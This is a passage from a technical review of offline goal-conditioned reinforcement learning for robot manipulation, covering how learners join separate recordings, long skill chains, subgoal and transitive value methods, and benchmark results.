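Progress scores could help with chaining by bringing the reward closer. With γ = 0.9, a single reward of 1 is discounted to about 0.002 if it is 60 steps away. A reward for opening the drawer might be only 20 steps away, where it would be discounted to about 0.12. Liang and colleagues used Robometer's scores to train IQL policies on a mixture of expert and poor recordings of two real tasks. These policies succeeded 2.4 times as often as policies trained with the best alternative reward, and γ = 0.9 worked best. However, the expert recordings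 showed the same tasks being performed, so the experiment did not test whether policies can join skills recorded separately.

Rewarding a robot with an accurate progress score can teach it to wait instead of finishing the task. Suppose a model scores an open drawer at 0.5, a gripper on the object at 0.75 and a retrieved object at 1, after which the task ends. If the robot earns the score of each state it reaches, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, waiting beside the open drawer is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + … = 5, while finishing the task is worth 0.75 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.65. *Event2Reward* (2026) instead uses progress as a *potential*. In the standard version of this technique, each step earns the task reward plus γp(s′) − p(s), where p is the progress score and counts as 0 once the task has ended. The best policy is then the same as without the scores. In the example, with a task reward of 1 for finishing,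 waiting is worth −0.5 and finishing is worth 0.4.

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) notes that false successes are a particular danger because training then reinforces behaviour that failed. A reward model may also give no credit for preparatory skills. To make Robometer follow the instruction, Liang and colleagues pair some videos with instructions for other tasks and set their progress to 0. A video of a drawer opening, paired with "take the object out", would then get 0 throughout, as in the 2020 experiment, and the learner would again depend on bootstrapping to connect opening the drawer with taking the object out. For a two-stage task, they had another model split the instruction into stages and used Robometer to detect when each was complete. Practice on the robot then raised success from 20% to 70%. Robometer also works from images alone, so a loose grip scores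 the same as a firm one until the object visibly slips.

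## Whether bootstrapping is needed for stitching

Robot-learning researchers usually credit stitching to bootstrapping. This holds in the five-state drawer example, where only the bootstrapped learner gave the closed drawer a value above 0. But the learners in that example stored their values in a table. A neural network also generalises between states that look alike, so it might join recordings without bootstrapping. Whether bootstrapping is needed matters in practice because bootstrapped methods are often unstable and hard to debug, and supervised learning is less prone to these problems.

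### Pairs that never occur together

Hindsight relabelling also works for cloning, using later states from the same recording as goals for each recorded action. *RvS* (2021) puts many such methods into one framework, which covers policies conditioned on either a goal state or a target return.

As with the goal-conditioned Q-functions, relabelling never pairs the closed drawer C with the goal L, the retrieved object. Ghugare and colleagues prove that such a pair can stay missing no matter how much data the same policies collect. In their counterexample, one data-collecting policy goes from state 2 through state 3 to state 5, and another goes from state 1 through state 3 to state 4, so relabelling never pairs state 2 with goal 4. The pooled data still contain both steps of the route from 2 to 4, and a policy cloned from them without goals would complete it half the time, because from state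 3 it would go to 4 or 5 with equal probability.

The usual guarantees for supervised learning cover only test cases drawn from the training distribution, so they don't cover this pair. The policy may still guess correctly. Suppose that the arm only ever opened drawers when it started from a closed one. Two rules then fit all of the training data:

- In front of a closed drawer, reach for the handle, whatever the goal.
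- When the goal is the retrieved object, reach for the object, whatever the state.

The first rule works in the test, while the second pushes the gripper against a closed drawer. Ghugare and colleagues saw both outcomes in a five-state puzzle. They ran training ten times on the same data, using a *decision transformer*, a cloned policy that also receives the recent history. In three runs the policy ignored the goal in the starting state and succeeded, and in the other seven it ignored the state and failed. When they changed the data so that the right action in the starting state depended on the goal, all ten runs failed. The simulated drawer recordings of 2020 resemble the changed data, because the arm did several things in front of closed drawers.

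Earlier tests had not revealed this weakness. Cloned policies did well on the mazes of D4RL, a standard set of offline datasets, but Ghugare and colleagues found that most start and goal pairs in those tests already occurred together in training. The direction of travel also depended largely on the position in the maze, so a policy could often do well without using the goal. They recorded new data in which each data-collecting policy travelled in varying directions within its own region, and the regions overlapped only slightly. They then tested policies on journeys from one region to another. The decision transformer and the simpler network from *RvS* both performed poorly. Ten times as much data barely helped the transformer, and extra layers made no difference.

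### Swapping goals between recordings

Since the missing pairs cause the failure, Ghugare and colleagues add them to the training data. For the recorded step from H to O, in which the arm pulls the drawer open, their method works like this:

1. Take the original goal, say O.
2. Find a similar state in another recording, such as the start of a grasp.
3. Pick a state from later in that second recording, such as L.
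4. Train the policy to pull the handle in H when the goal is L.

To find similar states, the software groups all recorded states into 20 to 80 clusters before training. It then swaps goals for half of the training examples. This improved the *RvS* policy in five of six mazes. It also improved *RvS* on all four tasks with camera images and the transformer on three of them, although it compared images only by the raw difference between their pixel values.

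The method uses no bootstrapping, but it needs a distance measure that groups the right states together. If a dark box in front of a closed drawer lands in the same cluster as an open drawer, the policy learns to put boxes there. Each swap also makes only one join, whereas the longest drawer test chained four skills, so an early step would need a goal three joins away.

### Asking for a high return

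A policy that aims for a return learns from the recorded states, actions and returns, and in the test the user asks it for a high return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data such a policy chooses each action with probability

share of the action in the recordings × P(target return | state, action) / P(target return | state)

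Every return recorded in front of a closed drawer is 0. If the user asks for a return of 1, the formula divides zero by zero, and the policy has to extrapolate. If the user asks for a return of 0, the policy copies what the arm usually did.

Chance can lead this kind of policy to choose poorly even when no stitching is needed. Suppose the recordings contain nine side grasps for every grasp from above, and that side grasps succeed 10% of the time and grasps from above 90%. The successful recordings contain equal numbers of each (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9). A policy conditioned on success therefore chooses each grasp half the time and succeeds in 50% of attempts, whereas Q-learning would always grasp from above and succeed in 90%.

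Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee that needs three conditions. A share α of the recordings from each starting state must achieve the target return, the outcome of each action must be predictable except with a small probability ε, and the target must fall at each step by the reward received. The policy's return is then at most ε(1/α + 2)H² below the target, where H is the horizon. If outcomes are fully predictable (ε = 0) and α is above zero, the policy reaches the target exactly. In the drawer problem α is zero, so the guarantee does not apply.

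They also tested whether networks can stitch without bootstrapping, by extrapolating to returns never seen from a given start. A simulated point had to get around a wall to a goal. One set of recordings led upwards from the start, and another led from the left side to the goal. The *RvS* policy did almost as well as the bootstrapped methods, because copying the first set took it to where the second began. The decision transformer failed because its history matched only recordings that carried on upwards. After the researchers added recordings that led rightwards from the start, the *RvS* policy failed as well. TD3+BC, a bootstrapped method that also imitates the data, also struggled with the added recordings.

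### Boxes on a grid

Monte Carlo value learning could do better than cloning, because it ranks actions instead of copying them. Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested it on their two box puzzles, in which an agent moves in four directions and can pick up or put down a box. The exact-stitching puzzle, Quarters, tests the move to the diagonal quarter. The generalised-stitching puzzle, Few-to-Many, tests the agent on boards where no box starts in place, whereas some always did in training.

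The researchers compared three kinds of value learner. DQN, or deep Q-network, is ordinary Q-learning with a neural network. Contrastive reinforcement learning, or CRL, trains a network to distinguish states that followed a recorded step from states drawn from elsewhere, so that the network's score rises with the chance of reaching a goal. It is a Monte Carlo method because it uses only states that actually followed. C-learning frames the same problem as classification and, like DQN, has a bootstrapped and a Monte Carlo version. The researchers trained each learner for 500 million steps and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

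With one box in the Quarters puzzle, bootstrapped DQN was almost perfect on both the training task and the diagonal move. CRL and Monte Carlo C-learning did much worse on the diagonal move than on the training task. Unfamiliar states probably don't explain this gap, since a single box cannot be split between quarters and the agent has seen it in all four. This is the clearest evidence that exact stitching benefits from bootstrapping.

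DQN's advantage shrank with more boxes, and with four boxes its success rate on the diagonal move fell to 0%. Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute this to the test being open, since an agent that moves one box ahead of the others reaches unfamiliar arrangements. Bootstrapping passes values between familiar states but cannot make the values of unfamiliar ones accurate.

The Few-to-Many results were different. With three boxes, of which the agent moved two in training, every method except Monte Carlo DQN did nearly as well in the test as in training. The bootstrapped versions of DQN showed almost no drop. The researchers think Monte Carlo DQN did badly because it explored poorly, not because it could not stitch. CRL also worked well with four boxes after training on three moves at a time. All methods did worse when training involved fewer moves.

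This puzzle is a mild test of stitching because once the agent has put one box in place, the rest of the three-box test is a task it knows from training. Every correct move also makes the board look more like the goal. Resemblance to the goal would guide a robot less well if it had to retrieve an object from a drawer, because opening the drawer does not make the scene look more like the goal image.

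Bortkiewicz and colleagues then replaced the critic, the network that estimates values, with a much larger one that had eight hidden layers of 1,024 units instead of two layers of 256. The larger critic narrowed the gap between training and test for both kinds of learner, and they conclude that size matters more for stitching than the choice between bootstrapping and Monte Carlo learning. But they made this comparison only on the Few-to-Many puzzle, so it is not known whether a larger critic would let Monte Carlo learning succeed on the diagonal move. Ghugare and colleagues found no benefit from size, but they enlarged a cloned policy rather than a critic.

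The grid also differs from the robot problem in ways that probably help all the methods. The agents collected their own data, so they could try actions they had overrated and correct the estimates. They had nearly 300 times as many steps as the simulated drawer data. With only six possible actions, they needed no separate policy network to propose movements, the part that failed at the handoff for Huang and colleagues. Bortkiewicz and colleagues list the simple grid, the small action space and the lack of a separate policy among their study's limits.

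### Distances that add up

A learner can also join recordings through the structure of its network. Let d(s, g) be the number of steps needed to get from state s to goal g. Such distances obey the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

for any intermediate state w. A distance with this property is a *quasimetric*. Unlike an ordinary metric, it can differ between directions, as when an object is quick to drop and slow to pick up.

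Researchers can build a network whose outputs obey this inequality even before training. If the network learns from the opening recordings that d(C, O) = 2 and from the grasps that d(O, L) = 2, its distance from C to L cannot exceed 4, even though no recording contains both states. *Quasimetric reinforcement learning* (QRL) relies on this limit. It makes the distances between states as large as possible while holding each recorded step to a length of 1. The distance from C to L then settles at 4, and the robot can choose actions that reduce it.

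*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) uses this structure to explain how a policy trained on nearby goals can reach distant ones. A policy is *invariant to planning* if it takes the same action for a distant goal as for a suitable intermediate state on the way there. Suppose such a policy acts perfectly for all goals within distance c. Given a goal at distance 2c, it acts as it would to reach a state halfway there, and from that state the goal is only c away. The same argument extends its range to 4c, 8c and so on.

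The proof assumes that the policy already succeeds for every nearby pair of states. If the openings end at O′, with the gripper on the handle, and no recording shows the arm letting go, the policy may be unable to make the short move from O′ to O, and the triangle inequality does not help with that.

In practice, each doubling loses some success. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach call the fraction that remains η. They tested CMD, a contrastive method with a quasimetric network, which *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.8 for CMD and about 0.5 for contrastive methods that used straight-line distances between learned representations. After three doublings, a policy would keep about 51% of its success with CMD and 12.5% with the other methods. CMD also retained more success than CRL with simulated four-legged and humanoid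 robots that had trained on goals up to 10 metres away, though no method generalised perfectly. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach did not test robot arms.

On the box grid, CMD learned more slowly than CRL and did worse in the test. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suspect that this is because every journey on the grid takes equally long in both directions, so a network with separate parts for symmetric and asymmetric distances is needlessly complicated. They did not test this explanation, and they compared the methods only in the Few-to-Many puzzle, where the training recordings share no intermediate state to which the triangle inequality could apply. The diagonal move does have such a state, so it would have more directly tested whether the triangle inequality helps.

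### Aligning states with what follows them

*Temporal Representation Alignment* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to a cloned policy on a real arm. The method, TRA, turns states, goals and written instructions into lists of numbers called representations. Training makes each state's representation similar to those of later states in the same recording and different from those of states in other recordings. It also matches each goal image with its instruction. The policy learns to copy the recorded actions, given the current image and the representation of the goal or instruction.

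In the drawer example, the grasps would teach the network to represent "object out" much like "drawer open", because one follows the other. A policy given the goal "object out" in front of a closed drawer would then act roughly as if the goal were "drawer open", which it has learned to reach. TRA needs no reward, value function or planner.

The theoretical guarantee is weak. The bound on the average squared error in the actions rises by 0.25 for tasks twice as long as the recordings and by 0.625 for tasks four times as long, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. The proof also assumes that states have the same distribution throughout an episode, which is untrue when a drawer starts closed and ends open.

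The robot results are better than this bound suggests. Myers, Zheng and colleagues trained on more than 50,000 recordings from BridgeData V2, a collection of tabletop tasks, and tested combinations absent from the dataset. With written instructions, TRA succeeded in 83.3% of attempts at tasks involving several food items, compared with 43.3% for the best alternative. Where a later step depended on an earlier one, the figures were 60% and 33.3%.

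One of these tasks was to take an item out of a closed drawer. TRA succeeded in 60% of attempts when given a written instruction and 40% when given a goal image. The same method never succeeded without aligning states over time. The margins of error suggest only about five attempts per method, so this result is uncertain, but TRA's advantage over the whole set of combined tasks is large.

Myers, Zheng and colleagues also report that TRA beat offline reinforcement learning by 45 percentage points on written instructions. That baseline weighted the recorded actions with a score derived from the contrastive loss instead of learning values by bootstrapping, so the robot experiment does not compare TRA with the kind of value learning used for the drawer in 2020. The training data were also different, since they came from expert demonstrations with written descriptions.

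The simulated tests of TRA included bootstrapped methods, and TRA had the highest score on three of five tasks designed to require stitching. On a task with noisy recordings of a single cube, however, it succeeded in 9.2% of attempts, while a goal-conditioned version of implicit Q-learning succeeded in 99.3%. A policy that copies its data also copies the useless actions in it, even if its representations help it to join recordings.

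### The same recordings with and without bootstrapping

Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, compare training with and without bootstrapping more directly, using offline data. They train a model to generate states that might follow a given state and action, then use these states as extra goals for a cloned policy. In the Monte Carlo version, the model learns only from states that came later in the same recording. In the bootstrapped version, it also learns from its own predictions at a later state, so its predictions can continue from one recording into another. In both versions, the policy learns by supervised cloning.

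The maze recordings are short, and many of the tests require the learner to chain several of them together. In the point mazes the learner receives the position of a point, and in the ant mazes it receives images of a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives average success rates.

| Method | Point mazes | Ant mazes, images |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 31% | 29% |
| Cloning, swapped goals | 50% | – |
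| Cloning, Monte Carlo goals | 37% | 40% |
| Cloning, bootstrapped and Monte Carlo goals | 79% | 56% |
| CRL (Monte Carlo values) | 4% | 56% |
| Implicit Q-learning (bootstrapped values) | 35% | 5% |
| HIQL (bootstrapped values, two-level policy) | 30% | 69% |
| QRL (quasimetric) | 58% | 1% |

Stitching in the point mazes is close to exact, since paths cross often and a position has few dimensions. Bootstrapping improved both goal generation and value learning there. Goals from a purely bootstrapped model gave only 45% success, so the best result depended on mixing in real later states. QRL reached 58% without bootstrapping, which contradicts the claim that only bootstrapped learners can stitch. But it succeeded only 2% of the time in a maze with random teleports, where the length of the best recorded path is a poor guide to how long a journey will take.

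With images, the order of the value learners changed completely. CRL did far better than implicit Q-learning, but HIQL, which bootstraps as implicit Q-learning does, did best. The choice between bootstrapping and Monte Carlo learning therefore explains little of the difference. This agrees with the results on the Few-to-Many puzzle, where the recordings also did not meet and most Monte Carlo methods did well.

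Lawson and colleagues also trained policies on simulated recordings that each showed one basic action, such as moving a cube or pressing a button, and tested them on sequences of actions. The generated goals raised cloning's success rate from 13% to 52%, while implicit Q-learning reached 29%. They report no Monte Carlo version for these tasks, so the contribution of bootstrapping is unclear.

For exact stitching, the evidence suggests that the learner needs some way to pass information from one recording to another. Bootstrapping is one way, and the triangle inequality and swapped goals are others. Plain cloning and Monte Carlo learning have no such mechanism, and they did badly on the diagonal move and in the larger point mazes. For generalised stitching, bootstrapping is neither necessary nor sufficient, and success depends more on whether the network represents the two sides of the join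 similarly.

None of these studies used the 2020 drawer recordings. With those recordings, a Monte Carlo learner would probably need goal images instead of the task reward, so that it could at least learn which actions open the drawer from the recordings of drawer opening.

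## How long a chain can get

In the longest drawer test of 2020, the policy had to chain four skills within 80 steps, and it succeeded in 76% of episodes. If the four skills are equally hard and fail independently, each succeeds about 93% of the time. At that rate, a chain of eight skills would succeed 58% of the time and a chain of 24 only 19%. The real decline could be steeper, because the values that guide the first skills become less accurate when the reward is further away.

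### Why distant rewards give poor guidance

With γ = 0.99, a reward 80 steps away is worth 0.45, one 400 steps away 0.018 and one 800 steps away 0.0003. The policy only compares actions, so small values are harmless in themselves, but the differences between actions shrink too. Many mistakes waste time without ruining the task. An action that wastes one step when the reward is d steps away lowers the value from γᵈ to γᵈ⁺¹, a loss of γᵈ(1 − γ).

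| Steps to reward | Value, γ = 0.99 | Loss from one wasted step | Value, γ = 0.999 | Loss from one wasted step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.45 | 0.0045 | 0.92 | 0.0009 |
| 400 | 0.018 | 0.00018 | 0.67 | 0.0007 |
| 800 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | 0.45 | 0.0004 |

A higher γ makes distant mistakes easier to detect and nearby ones harder. For a given distance d, the loss in value from a mistake is largest when γ = d/(d + 1). At 400 steps, even this γ gives a loss of only 0.0009. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (Zhang, 2026) analyses a simplified task of this kind and shows that the useful differences at early states can become small relative to the network's errors.

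Those errors also build up. Each bootstrapped update inherits the error of the next estimate and adds one of its own. If every update adds an error ε in the same direction, the total at distance d is

ε(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the accumulated error is 0.098 at 400 steps, more than five times the true value. Errors of opposite sign would partly cancel, but the maximum in the Bellman update favours overestimates.

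*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) measured this build-up in a simulated combination lock. The lock has between 256 and 4,096 states in a row, each with a right action that moves the agent forward and a wrong one that sends it back to the start. The data cover every state and action, and there is no discounting, so neither missing data nor a fading reward can explain a failure.

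One experiment compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that looks 64 steps ahead in each update. Both fitted their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's Q-values were much further from the truth, and its performance fell faster as the lock grew. Its errors increased with a state's distance from the end. Bigger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

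Even with perfect values, the policy has to use them to choose the right action at every step. Park and colleagues argue that this also gets harder the farther away the goal is, because the best first movement can depend on everything in between.

### Tests with up to 24 behaviours

OGBench has three groups of manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, which differ in how many short behaviours a solution needs:

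- *Cube* needs 1 to 4. The arm moves, stacks or swaps up to four cubes, and the longest task takes about 400 steps.
- *Scene* needs 2 to 8, also in up to about 400 steps. It has a cube, a window, a drawer and two buttons that lock and unlock the window and the drawer. In one task, the arm must unlock the drawer, open it, put the cube inside and close it again.
- *Puzzle* needs 2 to 24, in up to about 800 steps. The arm presses buttons in a grid, and each press changes the colour of that button and its neighbours. The largest grid has 24 buttons and almost 17 million colour patterns.

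Scripts collected the data by putting random cubes in random places, operating random objects or pressing random buttons, with some noise in the movements. The recordings were not made for any particular task and contain no rewards. In the test, the policy has to reach a given target state. Each environment has five pairs of start and target states.

Park and colleagues designed these tasks to require goal stitching, because the recordings need not include the particular sequence that leads to the target. However, the handoffs are easier than in the drawer problem. In larger datasets from the same scripts, a typical recording contains about ten behaviours in a row, so the data include examples of the arm finishing one behaviour and starting another. The maze tasks in OGBench better isolate the ability to join recordings. In a large maze with camera images, CRL, the contrastive method, succeeded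 84% of the time with long recordings but 11% of the time with recordings only a few squares long.

The table gives the success rates of the six reference methods when the policy receives exact positions instead of images. The two implicit methods are goal-conditioned versions of IQL, one of which learns only state values. QRL is the quasimetric method, and HIQL is a two-level method explained below.

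| Task | Cloning | Implicit, state values | Implicit, Q-values | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 6% | 53% | 68% | 5% | 19% | 15% |
| Two cubes | 1% | 36% | 40% | 1% | 10% | 6% |
| Three cubes | 1% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 4% | 3% |
| Four cubes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scene | 5% | 42% | 51% | 5% | 19% | 38% |
| Puzzle, 3 × 3 | 2% | 6% | 95% | 1% | 3% | 12% |
| Puzzle, 4 × 4 | 0% | 13% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
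| Puzzle, 4 × 5 | 0% | 7% | 14% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Puzzle, 4 × 6 | 0% | 10% | 12% | 0% | 4% | 3% |

Every method failed with four cubes, and only the two implicit methods managed two cubes with any regularity. Chain length is not the only difficulty, though. Cloning failed even with one cube, and implicit Q-learning did better on nine buttons than on one cube, perhaps because pressing a button is easier than grasping and placing a cube.

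The older test of this kind is Kitchen, from the D4RL datasets. A simulated arm has to complete four subtasks in about 250 steps, always with the same goal. By 2024, strong value learners scored barely higher on it than simple ones. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), policies trained on an extended version of the data scored 86 with IQL's values and 83 with values that only average over the recorded behaviour.

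### A thousand times more data

If the long tasks failed for lack of recordings, more recordings should help. For *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park and colleagues generated up to a billion steps for each of four environments, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The environments were the 4 × 5 and 4 × 6 puzzles, a version of Cube with eight cubes, and a giant maze for a simulated humanoid. They also made everything else as easy as they could by giving the policies exact positions and a compact description of the goal, and by leaving out test goals that might lead into unfamiliar states.

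None of the four standard methods solved all four environments, and all of them failed completely with eight cubes. Networks with up to 591 million parameters raised some scores but did not solve the tasks. The same methods solved versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripts, so poor data coverage is unlikely to explain the failures.

*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for three of these environments. With a billion steps of data, implicit Q-learning scored 20% on the 4 × 5 puzzle and 17% on the 4 × 6, compared with 14% and 12% in OGBench's tests. The 20% is an average over five tasks; the method solved the easiest every time and never solved the other four. CRL improved more in the humanoid maze, scoring 62% compared with 3% in OGBench. The networks and goal descriptions also differed, so the extra data may not account for the whole change.

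A billion steps of manipulation data contain about ten million short behaviours, which Park and colleagues consider similar to or more than the number in one of the largest robot datasets. A laboratory with a real arm could not rely on having this much data, even where it would help.

### Longer updates

A *multi-step return* reduces the number of updates between the reward and the start. Instead of looking one step ahead, the learner adds up n recorded rewards and then uses its estimate for the state that follows:

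Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

With two-step returns (n = 2), the closed drawer in the five-state example reaches its value of 0.729 after two sweeps instead of four. Over 400 steps, using n = 50 reduces the chain of updates from 400 to 8. A multi-step return cannot cross from one recording into another, so the link between opening the drawer and grasping still needs a bootstrapped estimate.

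The drawback is that the update relies on whatever the arm did during those n steps. If a recording shows the drawer opening and then closing again within n steps, the update gives the opening the value of a closed drawer. A large n therefore works well for recordings that are efficient over short stretches but impairs learning from those full of detours.

With the same network and training objective, multi-step returns substantially improved results on many of the billion-step tasks. Park, Oberai and colleagues tried returns of 1 to 100 steps and found that the best length varied between tasks, so a user would have to find it by trial on a new task.

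*Action chunks* avoid crediting one action with the effects of unrelated later ones. The policy chooses h actions at once, and the Q-function rates the whole chunk:

Q(sₜ, aₜ…aₜ₊ₕ₋₁) ← rₜ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + γʰ max Q(sₜ₊ₕ, next chunk)

Opening and then closing the drawer is now a chunk with a low value, so the learner can choose another. With h = 5 actions per chunk, a 400-step task has 80 decisions. But the robot cannot react to a slipping grip until the chunk ends, and the Q-function has to evaluate more numbers at once. The arm in these tasks uses five numbers per action, so each chunk has 25.

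### Subgoals

*Hierarchical implicit Q-learning*, or HIQL, gives the policy nearer targets. It learns one value function V(s, g) for all states and goals, and uses it to train two policies by weighted cloning:

- The high-level policy proposes a subgoal w, a state about k steps ahead. It learns from states that came k steps later in the recordings, with weights proportional to exp(β[V(w, g) − V(s, g)]).
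- The low-level policy chooses an action that leads towards w. It learns from recorded actions, with weights proportional to exp(β[V(s′, w) − V(s, w)]).

Suppose the goal is 400 steps away, γ is 0.99 and k is 25. Moving one step closer raises the value by 0.00018, which a small error can hide. Moving 25 steps closer raises it by 0.005, which gives the high-level policy a difference 28 times as large. The low-level policy only has to reach a target 25 steps away, where one step of progress raises the value by 0.008.

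On OGBench's manipulation tasks, HIQL did worse than implicit Q-learning when given exact positions. When given camera images, it was the best of the six methods on Scene and all four versions of Cube. It succeeded 49% of the time in Scene, where the best single-level method reached 25%. In Cube, it succeeded 89% of the time with one cube, 39% with two, 21% with three and 14% with four.

HIQL still learns its values one step at a time, so errors in those values accumulate. Zhang describes two methods that address this. One, OTA, learns the high-level values over longer stretches. The other, Zhang's own, keeps a single-level policy and adds rewards at intermediate states that seem to mark progress towards the goal. It beat goal-conditioned IQL on average and was competitive with two-level methods.

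SHARSA, the method that Park, Frans and colleagues propose in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, shortens both the chain of updates and the distance the policy has to cover. It works like this:

1. A cloned high-level policy proposes several subgoals, each n steps ahead.
2. A value function, trained with n-step returns, picks the best one.
3. A cloned low-level policy moves towards it.

The value function averages over the recorded behaviour instead of maximising. This is enough to connect recordings, as the drawer example showed, and choosing among proposed subgoals then improves on that average. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to score well above zero in all four billion-step environments, though neither mastered all four. With eight cubes, even a two-level policy trained purely by behavioural cloning did better than any single-level method, so part of the difficulty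 there came from the policy, not the values.

### Joining two half-length paths

Multi-step returns divide the number of updates by a constant. *Transitive* updates reduce it much further by joining two paths of similar length. If a goal d steps away has the value γᵈ, then the value of a path is the product of the values of its two parts, and the triangle inequality for distances becomes

V(s, g) ← max V(s, w) × V(w, g)

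where the maximum is over intermediate states w. Two 200-step values give a 400-step value in one update. Starting from single steps, nine rounds of doubling are enough for 400 steps and ten for 800. With randomly placed midpoints, Park, Oberai and colleagues prove that the average number of rounds is at most log d / log(4/3), or about 23 for 800 steps.

In the drawer example, the paths from C to O and from O to L each have a value of 0.9² = 0.81. Their product is 0.656, the correct value for four steps under this convention. But Transitive RL (TRL) never makes this update, because it takes midpoints only from recordings that contain both the start and the goal, and no recording contains both C and L. Any value TRL gives this pair comes from the network's generalisation.

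The restriction matters in practice because most states in a large dataset are not on the way to a given goal, and taking the maximum over all of them selects states with overestimated values. When the researchers drew midpoints from the whole dataset, performance dropped substantially.

They compared three kinds of value update on the billion-step data, with most other settings held equal:

| Environment | One-step bootstrapping | Monte Carlo | TRL |
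|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, 4 × 5 | 19% | 47% | 97% |
| Puzzle, 4 × 6 | 13% | 37% | 51% |
| Humanoid maze | 3% | 79% | 79% |

TRL matched the best multi-step return in each environment without tuning the number of steps, n. On the hardest 4 × 6 task, all three updates scored 0%. All three trained only on goals from the same recording, so the comparison tests how well they handle distance but not how well they join separate recordings.

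On OGBench's standard datasets, TRL's advantage was smaller. It beat implicit Q-learning 77% to 61% in Scene but lost 30% to 64% with two cubes.

*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) adds the missing step of linking separate recordings. Its method, DCRL, repeatedly halves a recorded path and learns the values of the shortest pieces first, so that each longer piece builds on estimates that are already partly trained. A second update combines multi-step returns with a form of goal chaining, the technique used by Chebotar and colleagues. Removing either part lowered performance. On the five hardest long tasks, DCRL averaged 64%, compared with 55% for the best earlier method.

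### Turning values into actions

A robot with good values can still fail if its policy makes poor use of them. Park and colleagues separated the two problems in 2024 by training value functions and policies on different amounts of data, in more than 15,000 runs. They compared three ways to obtain a policy from a Q-function, a step called *policy extraction*:

- Weighted cloning, IQL's usual method, copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those with high Q-values.
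- A *policy gradient* with a cloning term changes the policy's action in whichever direction raises Q, while keeping it near the recorded ones. It maximises Q(s, μ(s)) + α log π(a | s), where μ(s) is the policy's average action and a is the recorded action.
- Sampling takes several actions from a cloned policy and picks the one with the highest Q-value.

The choice among these methods often mattered more than the choice of value learning method. The policy gradient matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings, sometimes nearly doubling its score. Weighted cloning can only blend recorded actions, and a few steps with very large weights can dominate its training. A step with weight e¹⁰ counts almost 3,000 times as much as one with weight e².

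The one exception was a simulated robot arm with 48-pixel images, the setting closest to the drawer experiment. Weighted cloning scored 23 there and the policy gradient 20 with IQL's values, but with CRL's values weighted cloning scored 13 and the policy gradient 16. The general advice to avoid weighted cloning therefore has weak support for this kind of task. Park, Oberai and colleagues preferred sampling for the long puzzles, where the recorded arm might press any of many buttons and the good actions are far apart.

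The 2024 experiments also showed a problem that better extraction during training does not solve. The researchers let trained policies practise and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, the error hardly changed on recorded states, where the policies were already about as good as they would get. The error on states that the policies reached themselves went down, and success rose as it fell. In a chain of skills, a policy may enter an unfamiliar state at each handoff.

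Noisier recordings that covered more states helped, even though their actions were worse. So did a small correction at test time, which moves each action in the direction that raises its Q-value:

a ← a + β∇ₐQ(s, a)

These results seem to conflict with the combination lock, where errors in the values caused the failure. Task length probably explains the difference. Most of the 2024 tests were fairly short, and the choice of value learning method mattered more in one long maze with sparse rewards. The 2025 experiments removed unfamiliar states and used more flexible policies, which made the effect of accumulated value errors easier to see. A method for long chains has to deal with both problems.

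### Scores in 2026

The highest recent scores on Cube and Puzzle come from an easier version of OGBench, in which the learner trains separately for each task and the data include rewards for that task. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods in this version, all using five-action chunks on the manipulation tasks. The table shows the best of these results beside the best results without rewards on the standard datasets. The middle column comes from *Transitive RL*, whose policies received compact descriptions of the goal.

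| Task | OGBench reference methods, 2024 | No rewards, compact goals, 2025 | With rewards, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 40% | 64% | 81% |
| Three cubes | 4% | – | 72% |
| Four cubes | 0% | – | 54% |
| Scene | 51% | 77% | 80% |
| Puzzle, 3 × 3 | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Puzzle, 4 × 4 | 26% | 34% | 99% |

For the larger puzzles, TRL's 97% and 51% with a billion steps remain the best of the results discussed here.

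The new method of Dong, Yoon and colleagues, SQAM, produced the scores for three and four cubes, where the best earlier methods had reached 50% and 19%. It starts from a *flow policy*, which turns random noise into an action over several small steps, and adjusts those steps in the direction that raises the Q-value of the finished action. This works badly on the harder cube tasks unless training also includes the penalty

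c [Q(s, a_π) − Q(s, a_rec)]

where a_π is the policy's own action and a_rec the recorded one. Like CQL's penalty, it lowers the values of actions that the policy favours without evidence. IQL's way of learning values barely helped in its place.

SQAM did better with three cubes (72%) than with two (58%). Chain length alone cannot explain this, but the amount of data might. In a similar set-up, *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists one million recorded steps for two cubes, three million for three and 100 million for four.

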